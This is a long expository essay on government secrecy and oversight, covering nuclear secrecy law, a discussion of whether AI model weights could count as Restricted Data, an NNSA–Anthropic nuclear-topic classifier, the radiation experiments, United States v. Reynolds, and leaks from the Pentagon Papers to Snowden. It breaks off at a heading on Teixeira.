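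Keeping the graphite figure secret probably made little difference. Bothe would have found a published measurement harder to dismiss than Heisenberg's prediction, so Germany might have started looking for purer graphite a year earlier, but it would still have had to find it. German secrecy may have misled Bothe more than American secrecy did, because the German army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

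The physicists gave up little under their arrangement, because they could still claim credit later. But *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* judges that the secretiveness of Breit and Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, probably delayed the American bomb significantly. Briggs failed to pass on a 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible. The silence also gave information away, since a Soviet physicist noticed that American articles on the nucleus had stopped appearing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

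The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard's campaign had "a modest amount of success". He thought its main legacy was the review system, which grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Most who set up that secrecy expected it to end soon after the war.

### What Soviet spies obtained

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from almost everyone, including most of its own workers. *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, cites Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of the workers knew they were helping to make an atomic weapon. Officials had informed seven members of Congress. Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became president in April 1945. When he told Stalin about a powerful new weapon that July, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably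 because he already knew.

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the project, the most important being the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow, including plant designs and methods of producing bomb fuel. Two of them separately supplied the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which made Soviet scientists more confident that it was not a trick. They copied it for their first test in August 1949. The project's security officers did not know how much spying they had failed to detect. In their 1944 internal history, they wrote that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017).

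It is hard to say how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that they probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. Wellerstein said in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's material mainly to check and coordinate their own work, rather than as a blueprint. They still needed uranium, factories and thousands of trained people.

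Soviet engineers also had help from the Smyth Report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project that the US government released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped the report would show former employees what they could safely discuss. He thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical ones, but his critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline of what had worked. The critics had a point, since Soviet engineers used the report as a guide and a checklist.

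The wartime rules therefore kept the project secret from Congress and the public more successfully than from the Soviet Union. They may still have delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, since the spies did not supply everything. Germany seems to have learned little. But the need-to-know rule gave no protection against spies like Fuchs, whose work on the project required access to its secrets.

### How Restricted Data works

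The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, made nuclear information a new category of secret, restricted from the moment it was created. An early draft would have restricted only technical applications, leaving basic science free, but witnesses warned that nobody could separate the two. Early that year, while a committee was drafting the law, Groves had leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) relates Wellerstein's view that the new category might never have existed without the leak.

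The Act called this category Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country could face life imprisonment or death. Congress replaced the Act in 1954, partly so that companies could build power reactors. The new definition added weapon design and otherwise changed little.

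Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in several ways:

| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Mostly presidential orders | An act of Congress |
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | Its subject |
| Must the government own or control it? | Yes | No |
| When secrecy ends | On a date or event, by default after ten years | When officials decide to declassify it |

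The law covers private work because it defines the information by its subject, not by who produced it. When Congress wrote the definition, almost all work on the subject took place inside the government, so the question of private work seldom arose. But in principle, a person with no clearance could work out a piece of Restricted Data alone and then have no right to possess it.

The 1954 Act made declassification easier. Previously, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, could release information only if this would not harm national defense. After 1954 it could release information if there was no "undue risk". The Act also required it to review its secrets continuously.

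The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's secrets, limited the born secret doctrine in 1998. Privately produced information now becomes Restricted Data only if the energy secretary or deputy secretary personally designates it in writing. The secretary first did this in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. At least on paper, private nuclear work is now closer to ordinary classification, because a named official has to make a decision.

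### A book the censors could not mark up

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania whose case showed how hard it was to know what the law allowed. They had worked on radar during the war and had never had access to the bomb project. In autumn 1945 they held seminars on how the bomb worked, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report, and turned their notes into a book. They wanted to show that any competent physicist could work out the same information.

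The government asked two Los Alamos scientists to read the chapter on the bomb, and they found an idea in it that was still secret. They realized that telling the authors which passage to remove would confirm that it was correct, so they advised the War Department to say nothing. But Groves insisted that the section be removed. An official alleged that the authors had seen secret reports and asked how else they could have known a certain technical word, and one author answered that it was in the dictionary.

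The authors removed the section, but the new Act then made the situation worse. The Atomic Energy Commission worried that the 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript in circulation might all contain Restricted Data. An FBI agent asked the lead author to list from memory who had them. The lead author asked the commission exactly what it objected to. In February 1948 it replied that it could not approve the book, because "in several respects" the text did not match what he had agreed with the army. The book appeared late that year, when its contents were already out of date. One of the graduate students who worked on it later had that work held against him at a security clearance hearing.

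The commission usually responded to outsiders' work with "no comment", but it sometimes intervened. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop research on enriching uranium, although it had earlier given them permits for the work. The magazine and all four companies complied, so no court had to decide how far the law reached.

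### A student's design and a magazine's article

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He described himself as a below-average physics student and wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Wellerstein says that Phillips and other students who tried similar projects agreed to censor themselves.

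Three years later a journalist, Howard Morland, refused to cooperate. Morland, an antinuclear activist with little training in physics, wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*. He had no clearance. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the weapon. Insiders took the secret of the hydrogen bomb more seriously than that of the atomic bomb. Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb, "this time we have a real secret to protect", according to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book.

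The Energy Department declared his article Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication. It conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Officials justify classifying compilations with the same argument, that harmless fragments can be dangerous together. Here the government applied it to what a private citizen had learned from reading and interviews.

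Federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the article while the case went on. The law required the government to show that the publisher had reason to believe the information would be used to injure the United States. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren assumed this once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

The magazine appealed, and the appeal judges doubted that information could be called secret if a journalist had put it together from available sources. Before they could rule, others published essentially the same information, so the government dropped the case as moot and the injunction ended. The case remains the only time the government has gone to court to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data, so no higher court has decided whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional.

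The lawsuit also helped to reveal the secret. Without it, readers could not have told whether a theory from a journalist with little scientific training was right. By going to court, the government showed them that it thought the theory was worth suppressing. Wilson raises the possibility that officials themselves leaked the secret in this way. Neither he nor Wellerstein names a country that built a weapon with Morland's help, but such a country would have had no reason to say so. If the government had kept quiet, the article would have appeared at once. The lawsuit delayed it by a few months but drew far more attention to it.

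### The openness of the 1990s

Between 1993 and 1997, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary oversaw the largest release of nuclear secrets since the Smyth Report. She published a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields, the size of the country's stocks of bomb fuel, and most of its secret research on laser fusion. About a fifth of the tests had never been announced. A *Washington Times* columnist called her first press conference the most devastating attack on national security since Pearl Harbor.

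The Federation of American Scientists review attributes no harm to the releases. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because the review's author admired the initiative and was peripherally involved in it. But much of what O'Leary released, such as test lists and stockpile totals, would be of little use to someone trying to build a bomb. Her successors returned to older habits of secrecy, which officials justified as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

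Wellerstein told D'Agostino that access to written secrets rarely explains why countries succeed or fail in getting nuclear weapons. Politics, cost, materials and sabotage usually matter more. He thought the best argument for secrecy was that it might make weapons programs slower and more expensive, which would give diplomacy a chance. He also explained that officials keep so much secret because releasing any one technical fact seldom brings much benefit, while the worst case is terrible, so waiting always seems sensible. But those decisions add up to a huge number of secrets, and people outside government come to feel that they cannot discuss nuclear policy at all.

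### Could an AI model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. The Act does not require the government to own the information, and in its case against *The Progressive*, the government treated a new combination of public facts as Restricted Data. A model's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon might therefore be Restricted Data even if the model had learned only from public sources.

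What counts as secret may depend on how a model is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter what it tells users, so perhaps only particular answers would be secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and removing a filter is much easier. If users could extract nuclear secrets from those weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data as soon as training put the information there, and the developer could not recall them after release.

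The intent requirement might be less of an obstacle to prosecution than it seems. AI companies have publicly warned that their models could soon help people make nuclear weapons, and prosecutors could use such a warning to show that a company had reason to believe its model might cause harm. Using warnings this way would give companies a reason to stop publishing them.

The argument is plausible, but little precedent supports it. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* decision does not bind other courts. Under the 1998 rule, the energy secretary or deputy secretary would also have to decide personally that a company's information was Restricted Data. An official could do that for a written answer, but it would be much harder for a file of billions of numbers, because nobody can point to the part that contains the secret.

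It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain information. A model may have memorised a passage, or it may be able to derive the information from general physics. Frontier models are now well beyond undergraduate physics, so the second case matters more than it did when Phillips was a student. If the ability to derive a secret were enough, the law would cover any sufficiently capable model and, by the same logic, a good physicist. A sensible rule would have to depend on what a model outputs and how easily people can obtain it.

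Developers would face the same problem as the Pennsylvania scientists. To find out whether a model can reveal secrets, someone has to ask it dangerous questions and judge the answers, but a company's staff may not be allowed to know which answers are right. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and give companies of all sizes a clear way to have their models tested. They also doubt whether restricting information is the best approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct it. Controls on nuclear material would still work, because a model cannot supply uranium. But a model could give users continuing help with practical problems, which the Soviet Union could not get from a stolen document.

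Even on its broadest reading, the Act protects only nuclear information. It would not cover AI training methods, which some people want to guard by analogy with the Manhattan Project.

### A filter built without the secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has found a way to share some of its knowledge with an AI company. Anthropic says the agency's staff spent a year testing the company's Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine or energy policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

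Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones. The agency had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. In real use hardly any are, so even a small rate of false alarms would produce many more false alarms than real cases. After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some, including discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic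 staff who did not know it was running.

The agency had partly solved the problem that defeated the Los Alamos reviewers in 1946, who could not say what to delete without giving the secret away. It could describe what a worrying conversation looks like without explaining how a weapon works. The list probably still reveals something about what the government considers sensitive, but only to a small group with a reason to use it. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of how well the filter works. The filter also protects only models that a company runs itself, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

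## Radiation experiments and a bomber crash: secrecy that hid mistakes

Some of the nuclear secrets that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released in the 1990s were about hospital patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. Officials had hidden the results mainly because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. In the same period as the injections, the Air Force refused to show three widows its report on the plane crash that killed their husbands, saying that this would endanger military secrets. The report became public half a century later and described an aircraft that had been unsafe to fly. In both cases, the organisation that might be blamed also decided what people investigating it could read.

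### Plutonium in hospital patients

Manhattan Project workers handled plutonium without knowing how much of it the body would retain. To find out, researchers injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. They also injected six patients with uranium and five with polonium, another radioactive metal. President Clinton later ordered an inquiry by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which published the *ACHRE Report* (1995). The committee found that the doctors had expected no medical benefit for any of these patients. It thought the polonium patients had probably volunteered but the others had probably not knowingly agreed.

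The researchers tried to limit the danger by choosing many patients who seemed likely to die before a cancer could develop, but some of the diagnoses were wrong. Seven of the 18 plutonium patients lived more than ten years and five lived more than twenty, according to the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986). The Advisory Committee could not tell whether the plutonium had harmed anyone. The uranium experiment in Rochester, New York, was more dangerous, because the researchers were trying to find the lowest dose that would damage the kidneys. They reported slight damage in the sixth patient.

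The plutonium results still help protect nuclear workers. But the committee saw no reason researchers could not have got them honestly, since members of the public had written to volunteer for radiation research.

These injections were not typical. The committee identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people conducted between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses like those used in research today, and scientists published many of the results openly. In 1955 the chairman of an official advisory panel wrote that less than 5 percent of the government's atomic medical research was classified.

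### The 1947 memorandum

In December 1946 a former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project recommended declassifying a report on two of the plutonium patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the rules still protected. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the following month, and in February one of its declassification officers refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, a section of the Advisory Committee's report, quotes the officer's explanation that the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless someone had obtained the necessary legal documents.

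On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the commission turned this worry into a general instruction. In a memorandum, he told staff to classify as Secret, and not release, any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). That July, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, including one who had helped write the report, advised that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused, because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment.

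Until at least April 1949, insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before release. In one case, the insurance branch worried that a paper might arouse "claim consciousness" in former employees, according to the notes to the Advisory Committee's chapter on secrecy.

The commission also adopted better ethical rules in 1947, which gave it another reason to hide the injections. Its general manager required written consent and a reasonable hope that an experiment would help the patient. The commission applied the same conditions when deciding which earlier experiments to declassify, and the plutonium injections stayed secret because they met neither. This policy made the public least likely to hear about the experiments in which researchers had treated patients worst. Few researchers learned of the new rules because the commission barely circulated them.

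Haywood may not have broken the classification rules of his day, which allowed officials to protect the government's "prestige". Some officials may also have believed that a scandal would endanger the weapons program. But the commission was telling the public that it kept secrets only for national security. In 1951, a presidential order made national security the only grounds for classification, yet officials reportedly still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections. When the commission examined surviving patients in 1973, it hid the purpose of the examinations from two of them and told relatives of dead patients that the study concerned past medical treatment.

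Officials also withheld health information from workers. Deseret News described documents showing that government doctors had not told employees at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that they had illnesses probably caused by radiation. Officials tried to suppress a study that found the exposure limits for government employees had been too high, because they feared it would hurt morale. This secrecy was dangerous as well as dishonest, since workers who know that a limit is unsafe can demand a lower one or leave.

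### How the facts came out

The public learned about the injections in stages. The main plutonium report became available on request in 1971, and the commission interviewed the researchers in 1974. A House subcommittee asked the Energy Department for records in 1984. In 1986, the subcommittee's staff described 31 experiments on about 695 people and urged the department to trace the subjects, check their health and compensate them.

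Even so, the experiments surprised most Americans when the *Albuquerque Tribune* published a series about the plutonium patients in November 1993. O'Leary responded the next month by promising to release the department's records. By early January a government telephone line was receiving 6,000 to 10,000 calls a day.

Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee that month. Its fourteen members were all private citizens, and thirteen were experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the committee concluded that officials had kept information about human experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, and because they feared that public misunderstanding would threaten their programs. In a few cases, the secrecy had prevented subjects and their families from seeking redress.

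The American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and later dishonesty. That is hard to verify, because for most experiments the committee could not find the subjects' names or doses. The insurance and declassification branches had decided what to release, but only fragments of their records survived, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness* website. The Department of Energy reported that the government later settled with the 16 families of plutonium patients who came forward.

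### Three widows and an accident report

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force first argued that its regulations protected such reports. After a judge rejected this, the secretary of the Air Force added that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The judge asked to read the report privately. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded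 the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the decision without seeing the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson compared the problem to that of a witness who refuses to answer a question because the answer might incriminate him. A judge can't demand to hear the answer without destroying the protection, but accepting every refusal would invite abuse. As a compromise, Vinson said a judge should not insist on reading a document, even alone, if the circumstances showed a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. The more a party needed the document, the more closely the judge should question the government's claim of secrecy, but no need could override a real military secret.

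Chief Justice Vinson thought the widows had only a weak need for the accident report because they could have questioned the crash survivors. They did so after the ruling, then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

This became the leading case on the state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of court to protect national security. Trenga (2018), a federal judge, explains that a successful claim of privilege usually ends a lawsuit, regardless of the lawsuit's merits. Fisher, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, argues that after the September 11 attacks the government went beyond withholding particular documents and used the privilege to block challenges to whole programs. According to a Federation of American Scientists summary of his study, law professor Robert Chesney found no significant departure from past practice, though he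 thought the privilege had always been harsh and might need reform.

### Two readings of the report

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered the one on his flight. Investigators had traced the fire to one engine, probably to breaks in its exhaust system. According to *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, they found that the plane was "not considered safe for flight" and that the Air Force had not carried out two technical orders, an omission that may have made the fire worse. The crew had also shut down a second engine by mistake.

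Critics think the Air Force used secrecy to hide its negligence. Frost and Florence (2018) quote Fisher's conclusion that the crash report "contained nothing that could be called state secrets". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that the report mentioned secret electronic equipment but did not describe it.

The accident report named the electronics squadron in charge and said the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. It also described the B-29's engine problems and the repairs the Air Force wanted. A district judge thought these details could have helped an enemy in 1948, and that officials at the time could judge the danger better than anyone looking back.

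The government's reading gives a plausible reason to delete some lines, but not to withhold the whole report from a judge. The Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, a brief defending the Air Force, says the department knew of no indication that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified, and the widows mainly needed to know about the engines. The brief does give one good reason to doubt that officials invented the military secret to win the case. The government spent only a few pages of its 1952 argument on military secrets. It mainly argued that the executive branch could withhold any document if it judged that doing so served the public interest, for example by encouraging crews to speak frankly to accident investigators.

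Loether and other relatives asked the courts to reopen the settlement, alleging that the Air Force had deceived the judges. The Supreme Court turned them down in 2003, and an appeals court rejected their claim two years later. In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) wrote that the relatives had to prove an intentional fraud on the court. Because they were alleging perjury, they had to show that the officials' statements could not reasonably be read as true. The secretary had warned against revealing the plane's mission or "its operation", which could include how its engines worked, and the widows' own lawyers had read the phrase that way in the original case. The relatives therefore lost without any court deciding whether the Air Force had needed to withhold the whole report.

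### Overseers who depend on the agency

An agency that controls access to its records can prevent oversight without lying. Under *Reynolds*, a judge should examine a secrecy claim more closely if the other side shows a strong need for the document, but the best evidence of that need may be in the document itself. The widows could not argue that the Air Force had ignored its own safety orders, because they had not read the report. A patient who did not know they had been injected with plutonium had no reason to ask for the records.

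Congress has since created several kinds of overseers with access to secrets. The Senate and House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations into abuses by the CIA and FBI. Their members can question agencies in private, but they may not know which programs to ask about, and they cannot freely tell voters what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden, for instance, could only hint at the phone-records program before a leak revealed it in 2013.

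In 1978, Congress began requiring inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside. They can often see records that outsiders do not know exist. But the CIA's director may stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, and must tell the intelligence committees when doing so. Inspectors general also risk being fired, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

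Judges can now read classified documents privately in many cases. Congress authorised this for freedom of information lawsuits in 1974 and for some surveillance disputes in 1978. *Amicus Brief of Professor Barry Siegel* argues that the 1978 procedure greatly reduces the potential for abuse while preserving the state secrets privilege. But in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1978 law does not displace the privilege. Even when judges can read the documents, they may not know without technical help whether a detail such as a squadron's name matters.

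The trial judge in *Reynolds* had avoided that problem. He let the Air Force withhold its report but ruled against it for doing so, which made the government decide whether the secret was worth $225,000. The Supreme Court's ruling shifted that cost to the widows, so the Air Force had little reason to ask whether it needed to withhold the report. The judge's approach would be risky as a general rule, because people could bring weak claims against the most secret programs and win by default. But courts could use it when the plaintiff has other evidence of wrongdoing.

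Experts with security clearances can also fail as overseers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a panel of eminent medical and scientific advisers who understood radiation and could read secret papers. Its chairman warned about the costs of secrecy. Yet the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that commission officials had consulted their biomedical advisers while citing the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity as reasons to keep information secret. The minutes of the panel's first year stayed classified until 1994.

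The Advisory Committee itself was much more successful. Clinton ordered agencies to give it any relevant document, including secret ones, and they declassified some of the most important at its request. It held sixteen public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses and reached its own conclusions. Comparing it with earlier overseers suggests that they need access, technical skill, independence and a way to speak publicly:

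| Overseer | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Public voice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's medical advisers, from 1947 | Wide | High | Low | None | The injections stayed secret |
| Supreme Court, 1953 | Did not see the report | Low | High | Yes | The widows settled for less |
| House subcommittee, 1984–86 | Records the Energy Department supplied | Some | High | Yes | Its findings drew little lasting attention |
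| Advisory Committee, 1994–95 | Wide, on the president's order | High | High | Yes | It published its findings, and 16 families received settlements |

Four cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary, and the Advisory Committee had other advantages. The Cold War was over, most of the officials responsible had left, and the president wanted the facts made public. An overseer examining a current program would probably meet more resistance.

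The committee warned in 1995 that the government could still conduct research on people in secret and, under some conditions, without their informed consent. It recommended requiring informed consent in all classified research and having a panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances approve each project. Such a panel would have better access than the House subcommittee and more independence than the commission's advisers. But if everything it learned stayed classified, the public could not tell whether it was refusing bad projects or approving them all. The same problem affects outside testers of AI models who work under secret rules. The panel could at least publish how many projects it had approved and refused, and whether an agency had denied it any records.

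## From the Pentagon Papers to Snowden: does excessive secrecy cause leaks?

Critics of overclassification often argue that when officials classify more harmless material, insiders disclose more of the information that needs protection. This could happen in three ways.

People may stop respecting the word "Secret" once they have seen it on enough harmless documents. In 1956 the Coolidge Committee compared overclassification to Prohibition, which failed because people did not accept it as necessary and reasonable. Goitein quotes a head of the Information Security Oversight Office, who said that people, not safes or alarms, protect information, and that it is hard to make them comply once they lose faith in the system.

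Excessive secrecy also increases the number of people who need clearances, because even routine jobs come to involve classified papers. A 2020 government report counted more than 4.2 million people eligible to see classified information. In a group that large, some are bound to be careless or disloyal.

Finally, an insider may discover that a secret hides wrongdoing. If nobody with the power to act will listen, the insider may go to the press.

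The Moynihan Commission accepted much of this argument in 1997. It concluded that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall", according to Government Executive's *Panel*. It also found that most security breaches came from people who decided to spy well after they received a clearance, so vetting new employees carefully is not enough.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. It contained 3,000 pages of analysis and 4,000 pages of documents. According to *Rethinking the Pentagon Papers* (Schoenfeld, 2010), the history showed, among other things, that President Johnson had intended to bomb North Vietnam while denying it during the 1964 election campaign, and that intelligence officials had warned his administration that its 1965 escalation would probably fail.

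Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had written part of the study, came to oppose the war and gave the study to the *New York Times*, which began publishing it on June 13, 1971. The Nixon administration got a court order to stop further publication. On June 30 the US Supreme Court (1971) ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified the order.

Justice Potter Stewart wrote in his Pentagon Papers opinion that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He warned that cynical or careless people would disregard such a system and that others would use it to protect or promote themselves. Stewart was still convinced that the government was right to want some of the papers kept secret, though people often quote him as if he thought they were harmless. Justice Byron White, who joined his opinion, was confident that publication would do substantial damage. They ruled for the newspapers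 because the government had not shown that the damage would be direct, immediate and irreparable.

Before the hearing, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case, reviewed the items the agencies wanted to protect. He quickly decided that most posed no serious threat and pressed the claim for only 11. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication.

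The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* reviews each of Griswold's 11 items. The archive campaigns for openness, but its objections are specific enough to check. The first item was a set of volumes on peace negotiations, which Ellsberg had never leaked. Another was a 1961 plan to send troops into Laos, a step American law prohibited by 1971. Government censors later cut a footnote about Soviet weapons from one page of the official edition but left it on another.

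Schoenfeld accepts that publishing the Pentagon Papers posed no real threat to security, but he thinks it embarrassed American diplomats and showed allies that Washington could not keep secrets. He also objects that Ellsberg, who held no elected office, tried to force his own policy on an elected government.

The Pentagon had distributed only fifteen copies of the study, according to Nieman Reports' *The Press in Russia*, so too many clearances cannot explain this leak. Ellsberg's lack of another outlet explains more of it. In Common Dreams' *Why Pentagon Papers Matter Now* (2011), he recalls giving material to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1969. Its chairman, William Fulbright, would not publish it, partly because he feared the executive branch would stop sharing secrets with the Senate. Two other senators also turned Ellsberg down.

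But Ellsberg had already given secret documents to the *Times* in March 1968, before he approached any of these senators. He had just seen someone else's leak turn members of Congress against a plan to send 206,000 more troops, and he concluded that leaking could be patriotic. He still respected some secrecy, and later held back the volumes of the Pentagon Papers on negotiations for fear of disrupting peace talks, but he trusted his own judgment of what was dangerous more than the government's.

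### Manning and the shared networks

After the September 11 attacks, agencies tried to fix their failure to share intelligence by opening their databases to one another. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a Pentagon network that carried information up to the Secret level and was open to hundreds of thousands of people. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from military networks and sent them to WikiLeaks, including battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 cables.

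Some of this material should never have been secret. Goitein cites a cable whose author classified a description of a typical wedding in Dagestan, a Russian republic, as Confidential. The leaked files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay showed that the government had no recorded reason for sending many of them there. A 2010 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Afghan war documents point to overuse of government secrecy*, argued that Congress and the public needed such information to judge the war.

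But the military reports also named Afghans who had helped American forces, and the government had good reason to protect them. Officials warned that people would die. At Manning's trial in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage could not identify anyone who had been killed as a result of being named in the documents. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest". Neither statement rules out less visible harm, such as informants who stopped talking to American diplomats.

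Wide access explains the size of this leak better than anything else. Suppose that each person who can open a file has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that *n* people can open it. If they act independently:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, a file that 500,000 people can open has about a 39 percent chance of leaking each year. With 5,000 readers, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the formula treats everyone as equally likely to leak, when even a short list of readers gives little protection if it includes someone like Ellsberg. Still, the example shows that the number of people who can open a particular file matters more than the number who hold clearances.

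Overclassification was only partly to blame for Manning's access, since agencies had opened their networks to correct earlier, excessive secrecy. They could have shared cables widely without letting Manning, an analyst in Iraq, copy about 250,000 unnoticed, for example by limiting downloads and flagging unusual searches.

Manning said she wanted to start a public debate about American foreign policy and the wars. She also said she told a superior that Iraqi police had arrested people merely for criticizing the prime minister, and was told to drop the matter. This supports the idea that she lacked an outlet for her concerns, but most of what she leaked was unrelated to that complaint.

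### Snowden and the phone records

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The law was public, but officials had secretly interpreted it to mean that nearly all phone records were relevant, because a search of the whole collection might reveal a terrorist's contacts.

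Several overseers knew about the program, but few could challenge it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the collection, met in secret and heard only from the government. The court had supervised the program for seven years before it wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed the collection, and it wrote that opinion only after the leak. Many members of Congress did not know about the program, and those who did, like Senator Wyden, could not describe it to voters.

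Once the program was public, other people could examine it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no terrorism investigation in which the program had made a "concrete difference". The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Three courts ruled against it between 2013 and 2020, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, admitted in 2014 that the government would have avoided the public outcry if it had explained the program after September 11.

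Snowden had few promising alternatives for exposing the phone program. The court had already approved it, and the law gave intelligence contractors little protection from retaliation. He said he had raised concerns with colleagues. The NSA said it could find only one email from him, which asked a general legal question.

His other disclosures are harder to defend as a response to hidden wrongdoing. As a systems administrator he could reach far more than any one analyst needed, and he took many documents about spying on foreign targets. Clapper called the theft the most damaging in the history of American intelligence and said terrorists were changing how they communicated. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. That figure is officials' estimate of what he took and doesn't show how much journalists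 published. The government kept most of its evidence of the damage classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the disclosures did.

### Teixeira

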